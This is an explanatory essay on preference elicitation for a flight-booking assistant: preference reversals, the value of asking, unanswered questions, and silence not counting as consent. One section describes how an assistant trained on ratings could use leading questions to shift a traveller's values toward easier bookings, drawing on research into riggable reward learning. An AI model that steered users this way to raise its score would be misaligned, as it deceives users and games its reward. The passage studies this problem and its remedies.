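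Real money and careful instructions didn't remove the effect. In a third experiment, 14 students played the bets for money, and 11 of them contradicted themselves at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with a student who chose a safe bet over a long shot three times, but then priced the long shot at 550 points and the safe bet at 400. If he traded at those prices, the researchers could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and own no bet, and they could repeat the trades. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

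### Choosing against matching

People can contradict themselves like this even when no risk is involved. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) described two road safety programmes for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 and cost $55 million a year, and the other would reduce them to 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the more expensive one.

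Other people saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good. The expensive programme costs an extra $43 million and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 for each one. Most people who chose between the programmes were willing to pay that, but only 4% of those who filled in the missing number gave an answer that implied the expensive programme was better.

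Tversky and colleagues called this the prominence effect. The attribute people consider most important counts for more when they choose than when they match. People can choose by relying on an argument such as "lives matter more than money", but to match they have to work out an exchange rate. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* found that judgements of how strongly people prefer an option resemble choices, that naming an equivalent amount of money resembles matching, and that rating scales fall in between.

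A traveller who cares most about time might therefore choose flight C over flight B, which implies that an hour is worth more than $83.33. If asked what fare would make C as good as B, the same traveller might say $630, which implies $60 an hour. Both answers could be sincere, so the way an assistant asks partly determines the answer it gets.

### Practice and stable preferences

People can have preferences before anyone asks, and these experiments don't show otherwise. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the bets in each pair, and few people have ever had to price a gamble or a casualty. Many everyday preferences come from long experience or firm principles. A traveller who always wants an aisle seat or never flies on the Sabbath only has to remember that.

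Experience can also make people more consistent. The economists James Cox and David Grether reported in 1996 that after five rounds of an auction, people's prices for bets generally agreed with their choices. Some economists conclude that people discover their preferences through repeated decisions with real consequences. But repetition alone may not be enough. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment had practice rounds and considered every bet three times, but most still contradicted themselves.

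An assistant should trust answers more when they concern decisions the user has made often and seen the results of. A weekly commuter who has regretted both slow trains and expensive ones probably has a fairly stable v for that journey, but someone flying to Lisbon for the first time may not.

### What to do when two answers disagree

The assistant should first check whether the disagreement affects the booking. If both answers lead to the same flight, it doesn't need to resolve the disagreement yet.

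If the stated number and the choice point to different flights, the assistant shouldn't automatically assume that the choice is right and the number is wrong. In an earlier example, a traveller valued an hour at "$75" and then picked C over B. With the $50 noise scale, the assistant becomes 75% sure that v is 100 and books C. But if choosing makes the faster flight seem $100 more attractive, the assistant should be only 55% sure that v is 100. Booking C by mistake costs the traveller $70 and booking B by mistake costs $50, so the assistant should book C only if it is more than 58% sure. It should now book B, and resolving the contradiction would be worth up to $27.

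An assistant can describe the contradiction neutrally: "You picked the $700 flight, but you also said it would need to cost about $675 to match the $450 one. Which feels closer to right?" It shouldn't push for consistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 students who had contradicted themselves in the third experiment and tried to change their minds. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after hearing how someone could take their points, and two refused. Those who changed an answer may have corrected a mistake or just wanted the interview to end.

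If the traveller stands by both answers, the assistant can show the actual flights and let them choose. It should then be cautious about using that choice to set v for later trips.

The blog post *One-step hypothetical preferences* gives another reason to keep contradictory answers, which is that their pattern carries information. If a traveller values time more highly whenever a question mentions their daughter, the assistant has learned why time matters to them. The post proposes estimating how people would react to short questions that come before any others, so that an AI reflects their values instead of changing them. A commenter objects that someone might answer at random and later invent reasons to stay consistent. The post replies that its AI would mostly imagine the questions without asking them, but a travel assistant does ask, so the objection applies to it. The assistant can reduce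 this problem by starting with a short, neutral question and keeping a record of the first answer.

### Feeling understood and checking less

An assistant that gets a preference right can still make other mistakes. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an assistant's questions make users less likely to catch them. Its 180 participants were given imaginary decisions, such as renting a flat, buying earbuds or planning a trip to New York. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the assistant tailored its reply to their answers. The other half got a reply straight away, with those preferences filled in at random.

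Every participant saw three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement. In one task, the participant needed a smart lock fitted within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the reply unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted a correct reply unchanged | 61% | 76% |
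| Accepted a faulty reply unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reading the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Asked for a change to suit a preference | 19% | 11% |
| Named the fault in a faulty reply | 38% | 30% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the last. People who had answered questions also felt better understood, were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

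The extra acceptance was only partly a loss. People needed fewer changes to suit their preferences, which was the purpose of the questions. They also distinguished correct replies from faulty ones about as well as before, with a gap in acceptance of 24 percentage points compared with 22, but they accepted both kinds more often. People probably accepted some of the additional faulty replies because they had no other complaint about them. Acceptance of the faulty paragraph itself rose from 57% to 66%, which wasn't statistically significant.

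The clearest sign that people checked replies less carefully comes from within the group that answered questions. When the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, they accepted 60% of replies and named the fault in 23%. When it was in the part the assistant hadn't asked about, they accepted 43% and named the fault in 37%.

Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions or the tailored replies caused this, because the two always appeared together. Participants' decisions also had no real consequences for them, and people may check more carefully before they spend their own money.

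When an assistant decides whether a question is worth asking, it could account for users checking the result less carefully afterwards. Suppose one booking in ten contains a mistake unrelated to the question, and travellers miss mistakes as often as participants accepted faulty replies. Asking would then let an extra mistake through in 1.3% of bookings. If a mistake costs $100, this lowers the value of the question by $1.30. If it costs $1,000, the value falls by $13, almost all of the $13.90 that "A or B?" is worth.

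Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should check their work more thoroughly wherever they have asked a question, and should show users which requirements they have checked and which they have assumed. The researchers didn't test either suggestion. The first is probably the better starting point because it takes none of the user's time.

### Preferring a plan and being helped by it

Even a sincere and stable preference can be a poor guide to what will help. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. Language models wrote two plans for each question. Participants picked the plan they thought would help more, then used one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers measured each plan's helpfulness by how accurately and quickly people solved the question with it, adjusting for differences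 in skill.

The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. People weren't good at predicting what would help them personally either, since they did about equally well with the plan they had picked and the one they had rejected. They tended to prefer shorter plans. In one maths question, most people preferred a plan that used a basketball player's season totals. Only 30% of those who used it got the answer right first time, while everyone who used the other plan, which went game by game, got it right.

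Each plan had only about seven users, so the measure of helpfulness is noisy, which pulls the agreement towards 50%. But that noise can't explain why people did no better with the plans they had picked. The models that wrote the plans are now old, and the study covered only questions with a single right answer.

The participants all wanted the right answer quickly, but they wrongly predicted how to reach it. An assistant should therefore ask users mainly about their goals and work out for itself how to reach them. The traveller knows best how much a missed meeting matters, but not whether a 35-minute connection is long enough. Asking "Which route looks better?" makes the traveller judge both.

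### When an assistant gains by steering the answer

Developers often train assistants on users' ratings of the result. If an assistant's questions can change what users want, the assistant can raise its ratings by making users want something easier to provide.

Suppose a developer scores the assistant by the total cost of the flight, using the value the traveller places on an hour at the end of the conversation. A traveller with v = 100 gets flight C, for a total cost of $1,400. Now suppose the assistant asks, "Would you really pay $250 extra just to sit at home for three more hours?" and the traveller, embarrassed, now values an hour at $20. The assistant books A, for a total cost of $580. Its score has improved by $820, but at the traveller's original $100 an hour, A is $300 worse than C.

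An assistant that uses the value-of-information formula has no such incentive, because it assumes that answers reveal v without changing it. Training creates the incentive when it rewards anything that raises the final score. The developer could instead score the gap between the flight booked and the traveller's best flight, which would be zero for both A and C. But an assistant that wasn't sure what the traveller wanted could then gain by persuading them to want the flight it was about to book.

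Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal account of this problem. In their example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent advises, and banking offers easier rewards. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", then choosing whom to ask settles the career. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. A process is unriggable if the goal the agent expects to end up with, averaged over possible answers, is the same whatever the agent does. In symbols, let R be a possible goal, h a history of questions and answers, and π the agent's policy. Then

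Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

must be the same for every π. Ordinary Bayesian learning has this property, because the updated beliefs average out to the prior. The road safety problem doesn't, since an assistant that wanted people to favour the cheap programme could simply ask them to match instead of choose.

Being unriggable isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded for losing instead. White and black victories are still equally likely to be its goal, so the process is unriggable, but the agent now only has to lose, which is much easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world fix the right goal and the agent's actions can only reveal them:

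P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where μ is a possible state of the world. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one only reveals what both think.

Armstrong and colleagues also simulated the child on a small grid. Collecting money earns 10 points if the goal is banking, collecting a stethoscope earns 1 if the goal is medicine, and each step subtracts 0.1. The table compares an ordinary learner with one whose goal is fixed as whatever the mother would say. The mother's answer determines how both learners are scored.

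| What the agent expects the parents to say | What the ordinary learner does | Its score | Score with the fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, though it knows her answer, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

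The second row shows that this incentive can also lead to too few questions. Until the learner asks, it treats its goal as half banking and half medicine, so it can give itself 4.9 points for taking the money. Asking would commit it to medicine, where it can earn at most 1 point. An assistant with a similar scoring rule might avoid asking about the traveller's meeting because the likely answer would make the booking harder.

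### Can the incentive be removed?

The fixed goal in the table is an example of the counterfactual remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose. Under this remedy, the agent serves the goal that people would have stated if the agent had followed some default policy or had never been switched on. The travel assistant would serve the v that the traveller would have reported if asked a standard neutral question. It could still ask a leading question, but the answer would no longer change its goal.

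The remedy depends on the default. In the simulation, the mother counts as right because the default policy was to walk to her, so the fixed-goal agent scored better partly because of how the researchers defined success. For the flight, someone has to decide whether the neutral question should be a choice or a match, and the two can give different values of v. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Making the process uninfluenceable means settling a great deal in advance, which is difficult when users learn what they want as they go.

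*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) drops the assumption that there is one right goal to find. In its model, a person's goals can change and the AI can influence them, so the same event can be good by the person's earlier goals and bad by their later ones. The developer then has to decide which goals count. If the flight is scored by the original v, the traveller would be held to $100 an hour even after learning that their meeting was cancelled. Scoring it by the final v would reward the AI for asking the leading question. Allowing only actions acceptable under every v the traveller might come to hold could rule out most useful conversation.

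Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for this setting. They find that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The problem is worse for some developers than others, because an assistant that advises the same person for years has far more opportunity to influence them than a travel assistant that has only a few minutes.

A developer can also test for steering directly by randomly giving users either questions that the trained assistant chose or a fixed neutral set, then comparing the average v each group reports afterwards. A difference doesn't prove manipulation, since the assistant's questions may have reminded people of something important. But if its questions consistently move people towards options that are easier to provide, the developer should find out why.

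### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think the difficulty starts with making preferences the target. They argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons. The traveller, for example, prefers C to B because C gets them home before their daughter goes to bed. An assistant that knows only that they prefer C can't tell that this preference should disappear on a night when the daughter is away.

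They add that preferences can be incomplete, as with the traveller who couldn't weigh $250 against an evening at home. Preferences also change, and some adapt to bad circumstances. A person who could only ever afford the slowest flight may no longer want anything better. So satisfying "the user's preferences" isn't a well-defined task until somebody says which preferences count.

One response is to aim for informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution. It works when someone changes their mind because they learned a fact, but not when their values change and neither the old values nor the new ones are better informed.

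They propose aligning a general assistant with standards for a good assistant, which society would have to negotiate. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what the user wants. It recognises hard choices and helps the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's interests. On this view, the leading question about sitting at home is wrong even if the traveller ends up perfectly satisfied with A.

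Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that an assistant that adds up its rewards across different instructions has an incentive to persuade users to give easier ones. They suggest building it to compare outcomes only for the same sequence of instructions, with no preference between one sequence and another. It would then try to do each task well but have no consistent incentive to influence which task it gets. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

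Defenders of preferences can reply that standards for a good assistant are vaguer than preferences and give designers more room to impose their own views. Someone who prefers the slow, cheap flight may not welcome an assistant that questions whether poverty has shaped their tastes. Stating a preference at least lets users overrule the designer. Negotiation doesn't fully answer this serious objection, because the result could still suit some users badly.

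Under this proposal, an assistant would still need to ask questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write that a good assistant has to learn each user's preferences, and they give travel planning as a case where people can usually weigh time against comfort and cost. For most bookings, their assistant and one that only satisfies preferences would ask similar questions and choose the same flight. But theirs would have more reason to ask what the traveller wants to do with the time saved, and to treat the answer as evidence about the traveller's values rather than a goal to satisfy. If the traveller's answers changed during the conversation, it would also have to consider whether the traveller had learned something or had just been swayed by the way it asked.

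## When can a user ignore a question without harm?

The assistant asks "A or B?" and the traveller doesn't reply. Whether the silence harms them depends on what we compare the resulting service with. We can compare it with the service they would have had if the assistant had never asked (the unasked baseline) or if they had answered (the answered baseline).

If a traveller with v = 20 ignores the question and the assistant books flight B, their total cost is $650, the same as if the assistant hadn't asked. If they had answered "A", the assistant would have booked flight A at a total cost of $580, saving them $70.

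An optional question has to meet the unasked baseline, meaning that a user who ignores it ends up no worse off than if the assistant hadn't asked, apart from the moment spent noticing it. No design can guarantee the answered baseline, where a user who ignores the question does as well as if they had answered. The assistant can't tell silent travellers apart, so it gives them all the same flight. Travellers who answer get flights that depend on their answers, so some silent travellers must miss the flight they would have got by answering. The only exception is a question that isn't worth asking because every answer leads to the same flight.

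An agent sometimes does worse when it asks a question and the user answers. Li and colleagues compared runs of the same web task with and without a question, and found that four models did better with a question and five did worse. In one task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the site had data for 2024, and every run failed. The agent passed when it worked from the original request without asking.

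Philosophers define harm with a similar comparison. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula that compares the result with that of a default action. The right default depends on the case. It might be a placebo for a new drug, or normal clinical practice for a careless doctor. For an assistant's question, the natural choice is whatever the assistant would have done without asking. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also requires the result to fall below a default level of utility. If B counts as acceptable service, the $20 traveller who stays silent has missed a benefit but suffered no harm on either account.

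### The value of a question that may get no answer

Let s be the probability of silence, and assume for now that it is the same for every traveller. Everyone who notices the question bears the cost of reading it, but only those who reply bear the cost of answering. The value of asking is then

(1 − s) × (value of information − cost of answering) + s × D − cost of reading,

where D is the average gain or loss to silent users if the assistant treats them differently from how it would have treated them without asking.

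The question "A or B?" is worth $23.33 if everyone answers correctly. If half of travellers stay silent and the assistant books B for them, D is zero and the question is worth $11.67 before costs. If the form instead has A already selected and the assistant reads silence as "A", the question loses $33.33, because A costs the average traveller $90 more than B, making D −$90. A silent $20 traveller gains $70, but the $60 traveller loses $90 and the $100 traveller loses $250.

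The value of asking depends on whether noticing the question or answering it costs the user more. In an earlier example, asking "A or B?" had a net value of $3.33 after subtracting the $20 cost of interrupting the traveller. If half of travellers don't answer and the whole $20 comes from answering, the silent ones avoid that cost and asking still has an average net value of $1.67. If the $20 instead comes from noticing the question, every traveller bears it and asking has an average net loss of $8.33.

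An assistant that expects an answer every time will ask too often. In REVOIR, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues model a user who always replies. In the flight example, an assistant using that model would ask "A or B?" even if noticing the question cost every traveller $15. If half of the travellers didn't answer, asking would result in a net loss of $3.33.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test with an inattentive user, mentioned earlier, shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. The simulated user brushed off one question in five with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." When the assistant's first answer was final, REVOIR still gave the best answers with both Llama models tested. When they raised the rate of brush-offs to as much as 90% with the smaller model, REVOIR held up, while simpler prompting methods gave visibly worse answers. But a brush-off is still a message the assistant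 can read, and the test didn't include users who send nothing, such as those who have closed the window.

*HARPS* (2021), a planning method for robots that ask people for help with a search, accounts for questions that get no reply. It treats "None" as a possible observation after a question and gives the person a fixed, known probability of responding. The answers to a question must therefore help enough to make up for the times when nobody replies. The probability of a response doesn't depend on where the target is, so "None" doesn't change the robot's belief about the target's location.

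*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* also uses the same response probabilities in every situation, which it describes as pragmatic because accurate probabilities for each situation would be hard to obtain.

### When silence depends on the user

For the flights, the assumption is doubtful. A minute is worth $1.67 to the $100 traveller and 33 cents to the $20 traveller, so the people who value time most have the most reason to ignore a question. If silence rates differ, silence is evidence, and Bayes' rule gives

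P(v | silence) ∝ P(v) × P(silence | v).

The table shows three possible patterns. A is never the best flight after silence in any of them.

| Silence rate for v = 20, 60 and 100 | Belief after silence | Expected cost of B | Expected cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | **$1,050** | $1,120 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | **$1,210** | $1,232 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.69 | $1,296 | **$1,292** |

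With silence rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, silence raises the probability that the user is the $100 traveller, but B is still the best booking. Asking "A or B?" is worth $18.67, compared with $11.67 when everyone is silent half the time, because only the $20 travellers gain from the question and most of them answer it.

With rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, C becomes the best flight to book when a traveller doesn't answer. Booking it saves these travellers $3.85 each on average. But ignoring the question gets a traveller with v = 60 a flight that is $70 worse for them than B, and a traveller with v = 20 one that is $190 worse.

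When a user ignores a question, the assistant can follow one of two rules. Under the neutral rule, it acts as if it had never asked, so it books B. Under the inference rule, it acts on what it infers from the silence, so it books C. If the assistant correctly estimates how often users with each goal stay silent, the inference rule does at least as well on average, by the same argument as Good's theorem. But only the neutral rule guarantees every silent user the same outcome as if the assistant had never asked.

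The case for the inference rule is weak when there is so little evidence. If the assistant books C because it assumes rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, but the true rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, silent travellers lose $22 each on average. If silence is unrelated to v, they lose $70. Both losses are much larger than the possible gain of $3.85. The rates are also hard to learn, because silent travellers don't reveal their v. The assistant would need later evidence, such as which of them changed their bookings.

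When silence is strong evidence of a traveller's preference, however, the neutral rule can be expensive. If 99% of $100 travellers ignored the question and only 1% of the others did, booking C would save silent travellers about $46 each. The neutral rule would forgo all of that saving to protect the very few who prefer B.

Richens and colleagues take a position between the two rules. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Four in five patients survive with either treatment, but the second kills some people who would have lived without it. An agent that considers only survival rates can't choose between them. Richens and colleagues therefore separate an action's expected benefit from its expected harm, both measured against the default, and multiply the harm by 1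 + λ, where λ is the agent's harm aversion.

When the silence rates are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, booking C instead of B after silence has an expected benefit of $34.62 and an expected harm of $30.77. An assistant with λ above 0.125 would therefore keep B. With the much stronger evidence in the 99% example, it would keep B only if λ were above 18. So even a slightly harm-averse assistant would follow the neutral rule when silence is weak evidence, but a strongly harm-averse one might still act on very strong evidence.

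Another drawback of the inference rule is that it can make an optional question mandatory. A $60 traveller who knows that silence leads to C has to answer just to keep B. For an optional question, the neutral rule is better unless the user can easily undo what the assistant infers.

### What statisticians do about missing answers

Survey researchers have long faced the same problem, because people leave questions blank. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out two conditions under which a Bayesian may ignore the reasons for the gaps. First, the data must be missing at random, meaning the chance of a gap may depend on what the researcher has observed but not on the missing value. Second, the process that causes the gaps must be "distinct" from the quantity of interest, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the other. Rubin shows that these are the weakest general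 conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct conclusions.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains the categories that grew out of this work. For the flight assistant they might look like this:

- **Missing completely at random:** some notifications fail to arrive, and this is equally likely for every traveller.
- **Missing at random:** people who write at midnight reply less often, but among them silence is unrelated to v. The assistant can see when they wrote, so it can learn from the time and ignore the silence.
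- **Missing not at random:** among travellers who look identical to the assistant, those with a higher v reply less often.

Ignoring silence gives the assistant the wrong belief about v only in the last case. A wrong belief doesn't always lead to a wrong booking, as the middle row of the table shows. The neutral rule restricts only what the assistant does, so the assistant can update its belief after silence, use that belief to choose a later question, and still book B.

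Silence causes a different problem when an assistant pools answers to learn what travellers usually want. Suppose it asks many people for their hourly rate, those who reply do so accurately, and the silence rates are again 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The answers will average about $41, although the true average is $60. That is close to $37.50, below which A would become the default for everyone. An assistant that doesn't correct for this will gradually fit its defaults to the people who have time to answer questions.

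### "I don't know" and other non-answers

A user may never see a question, may see it and not care, or may want to answer but be unable to. For example, someone who reports a software bug may be asked how the program works internally and not know.

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) tested a program that learned how someone likes a car to drive. It showed the person two short drives and asked which one they preferred, then which of seven features, such as speed or distance from other cars, mattered most to that preference. If the person answered "I don't know" to the question about features, the program applied the neutral rule to that question and learned from the preference alone.

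In the model, a person says "I don't know" if the probability of naming each of the d features is within ε of 1/d, so that no feature stands out. A pilot study put ε at 0.066. With seven features, the person says "I don't know" if every probability is between about 8% and 21%.

In simulation, letting the user skip questions helped. For one set of true preferences, after 40 questions, the program gave a probability of 0.6 to preferences close to the true ones when the user had to answer every question, and 0.8 when the user could skip. But when the program also used the model to avoid questions that the user might skip, the probability fell to 0.23, about as bad as never asking about features. Basu and colleagues suspect the cause was volume removal, the criterion they used to choose questions, which gives "B or B?" a high score. Under their model, a skip also means that the features mattered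 about equally, but the program didn't use this information.

Ten people then tried the method, with the option to skip questions. They chose the drive learned with feature questions over the one learned from preferences alone in 74% of comparisons. Nobody tried a version without that option, so the evidence that skipping helps comes only from the simulation.

An "I don't know" can be more informative than silence. With the $50 noise scale, only the traveller with v = 100 is close to torn over "B or C?", and that traveller picks C 73% of the time. If people say "I don't know" only when they are torn, the reply is evidence for C, and a wrong guess costs them at most $50. But someone who has never thought about the value of their time might give the same reply, and the assistant could then easily book the wrong flight.

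Silence is usually better evidence about whether someone wants to answer questions at all. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a robot estimates how likely its human partner is to help. After the person refused twice in a row, the estimate fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person accepted its next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. Without this estimate, the robot would have kept asking someone who didn't want to help.

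The robot could also give up too soon. In a toy example, one refusal lowered the estimate to 25% and the robot took over almost all the remaining steps, even though the researchers had programmed the person to agree the second time. The robot was asking for physical help, but an assistant can learn from unanswered questions in the same way.

### Conditions for an optional question

A user can safely ignore a question if the assistant meets these conditions:

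1. It has a workable default. Without an answer, it can still recommend B.
2. It doesn't stall. It carries on with its work, and acts while the default is still available.
3. It doesn't draw unfounded conclusions. It doesn't read silence as "A", or as proof that the traveller is rich or in a hurry.
4. It doesn't keep asking, and it doesn't give silent users worse service.
5. It doesn't treat silence as a reason to do anything the user can't undo.

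A question is optional if the assistant has a workable default to use when the user ignores it, and necessary if it doesn't. If the assistant needs a passport number to book any flight, a traveller who ignores the question gets no ticket. They are technically no worse off than if the assistant hadn't asked, since they would have had no ticket then either, but telling them the question is optional would be misleading.

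Waiting for a reply can make a helpful question harmful. If half of travellers are silent and the fare for B rises by $30 before the assistant stops waiting, "A or B?" goes from a gain of $11.67 to a loss of $3.33, even if the delay doesn't affect anyone who answers. If B sells out, a silent $60 traveller is at least $70 worse off. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof that a question never hurts on average applies only when asking doesn't change the available actions or their values, so it doesn't cover a question that delays the booking.

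Repeated questions can look worthwhile on average and still harm people who ignore them. Suppose the assistant initially considers every reply rate equally likely, so it expects a reply with probability one half. That probability falls to one third after one unanswered request, one quarter after two and one fifth after three. If noticing each request costs the traveller $5, asking "A or B?" has a net value of $6.67 at first, $2.78 after one unanswered request and $0.83 after two. After three, asking again would have a net loss, but a traveller who never replies has already lost $15 by noticing the requests.

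Worse service is harder to detect, because nobody sees what the assistant would have done without asking. A developer who wanted more answers could make the default worse, for example by giving A to travellers who don't answer. Answering would then look more valuable, and silent travellers would be no worse off than under that default. The baseline therefore has to be the best the assistant could do without asking.

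### Why silence can't give permission

The last of these conditions matters most when the assistant asks, "May I charge $450 to your card?" Silence has to count as "no". This follows from the neutral rule, because the assistant would have had no authority to charge the card if it had never asked, and the traveller doesn't grant any by ignoring the question. This holds even if the assistant is almost sure that the traveller would agree.

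European data protection law follows the same principle. The preamble to the General Data Protection Regulation, as quoted in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, states that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity should not count as consent to the use of personal data. The law firm White & Case reports that the EU's Court of Justice applied this to website cookies, ruling that consent requires a positive action. A pre-ticked box left untouched doesn't show whether someone agreed or never read it. These rules cover personal data, not plane tickets, but an unanswered request to pay is ambiguous in the same way. The preamble also states that electronic requests for consent should be clear, concise and not unnecessarily disruptive, so it doesn't support asking about everything.

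AI researchers have written similar rules. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a method by Zhang and colleagues in which an agent may change some features of its surroundings but must ask its supervisor about changing others. If the supervisor doesn't reply, the agent can leave those features alone. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, penalises an agent that cancels or rebooks without confirmation when the user's request is ambiguous or contradicts the records. In its example, a caller reports a four-hour delay but the system shows 45 minutes. The test also penalises an agent for asking vague questions when it already has enough information to act.

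The assistant should treat silence as a "no" only to the action it asked about. Silence isn't evidence that the traveller dislikes B, so the assistant should keep holding B if it can. The hold may still run out and the fare may rise by $100, but the question wouldn't have caused that loss, because the assistant needed permission to buy the ticket anyway. If the traveller had already written "book anything under $500", the assistant wouldn't need to ask. In Li and colleagues' tests, agents asked a question in 16% of runs where the user told them to act and in 78% of runs where the user wanted to review the action first. They were right to ask more often in the second case, but they still asked nothing in more than a fifth of those runs.

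### Who loses most by staying silent

Even when a question meets all of these conditions, some users can lose more than others by ignoring it instead of answering. The assistant chooses its default to suit the typical user, so a $60 traveller loses nothing by ignoring "A or B?", while a $20 traveller misses the chance to save $70.

*When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies this with a simple model. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and on each preference a user differs from their group with probability p. The assistant can ask about some preferences and must guess the rest. It scores one point for each correct guess and zero for each preference it asks about, because the burden of the question cancels the benefit.

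Suppose there are ten preferences, 90% of users belong to the larger group, and p is 0.1. The best policy for the average user is to ask nothing and assume that everyone shares the majority's tastes. On average, the assistant then gets nine of the ten preferences right for a member of the larger group, but only one for a member of the smaller group.

Park and colleagues then give extra weight to users who are badly served. They tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where the assistant had to guess which two each person liked best. Each question reduced a user's welfare by 0.3 of what a correct guess added. Four questions were best for average welfare. As badly served users were given more weight, the best number rose to nine, and then to all ten. In the theoretical model, where a question reduces welfare by as much as a correct guess adds, the best number can rise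 at first and then fall back to zero as that weight increases. More questions therefore help unusual users only if each question reduces welfare by a small enough amount.

In the model, every user answers, answering is equally burdensome for everyone, and the assistant has exact information on how common each taste is. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the real burden varies from person to person. People who are short of time or reading in a second language have more reason not to answer, and if they also have unusual tastes, extra questions will do little to help them.

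Suppose 80% of travellers have v = 60, 10% have v = 20 and 10% have v = 100. Asking "A or B?" is then worth $7 on average, because the $20 travellers save $70 each and the others save nothing. If noticing the question costs everyone $5, the assistant should ask. But if half of the $20 travellers ignore it, the average value falls to $3.50, and an assistant that considers only the average will stop asking. The $20 travellers who would have answered then also lose their chance to get A.

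## How can an assistant be designed so that unanswered questions do little damage?

Suppose the traveller asks an agent at 11 p.m. to book Friday's flight to Lisbon and allows it to spend up to $500. The agent searches for 20 minutes and then asks which of the three flights they want, but they are already asleep. At 2 a.m. the fare for flight B will rise from $450 to $550, but the fares for A and C will not change. The traveller will wake and answer at 7 a.m.

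| What the agent does | Total cost if v = 20 | Total cost if v = 60 | Total cost if v = 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys B before 2 a.m. | 650 | 1,050 | 1,450 | 1,050 |
| Waits, then books the traveller's choice at 7 a.m. | 580 | 1,120 | 1,400 | 1,033 |
| Holds B at $450, then books the traveller's choice at 7 a.m. | 580 | 1,050 | 1,400 | **1,010** |

Waiting is better on average than buying B, even though the fare rises, because the $20 and $100 travellers don't want B. But without the question, the agent would have bought B straight away. If it waits, the $60 traveller has to switch to C and ends up $70 worse off than if the agent had never asked, so the question is no longer optional. Buying B just before 2 a.m. prevents that loss but gives up $17 on average. A hold avoids both problems, if the airline offers one.

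### Ask, wait and withdraw

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes an early design for unanswered questions in LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the user's email and offered to schedule the meetings it found there. A classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was moderate, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit if it was high.

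If the user didn't answer, LookOut's animated character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. How long it waited depended on the estimated probability that the user wanted help, and it waited longer if the user said "hmmm". Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler who notices when someone is too busy to reply.

To choose between acting and doing nothing, LookOut compared its estimate with a threshold, p*, at which the two have the same expected utility. Let b be what the user gains if the program acts and they wanted it to, and c what they lose if it acts and they didn't. At the threshold p* × b = (1 − p*) × c, so

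p* = c / (b + c).

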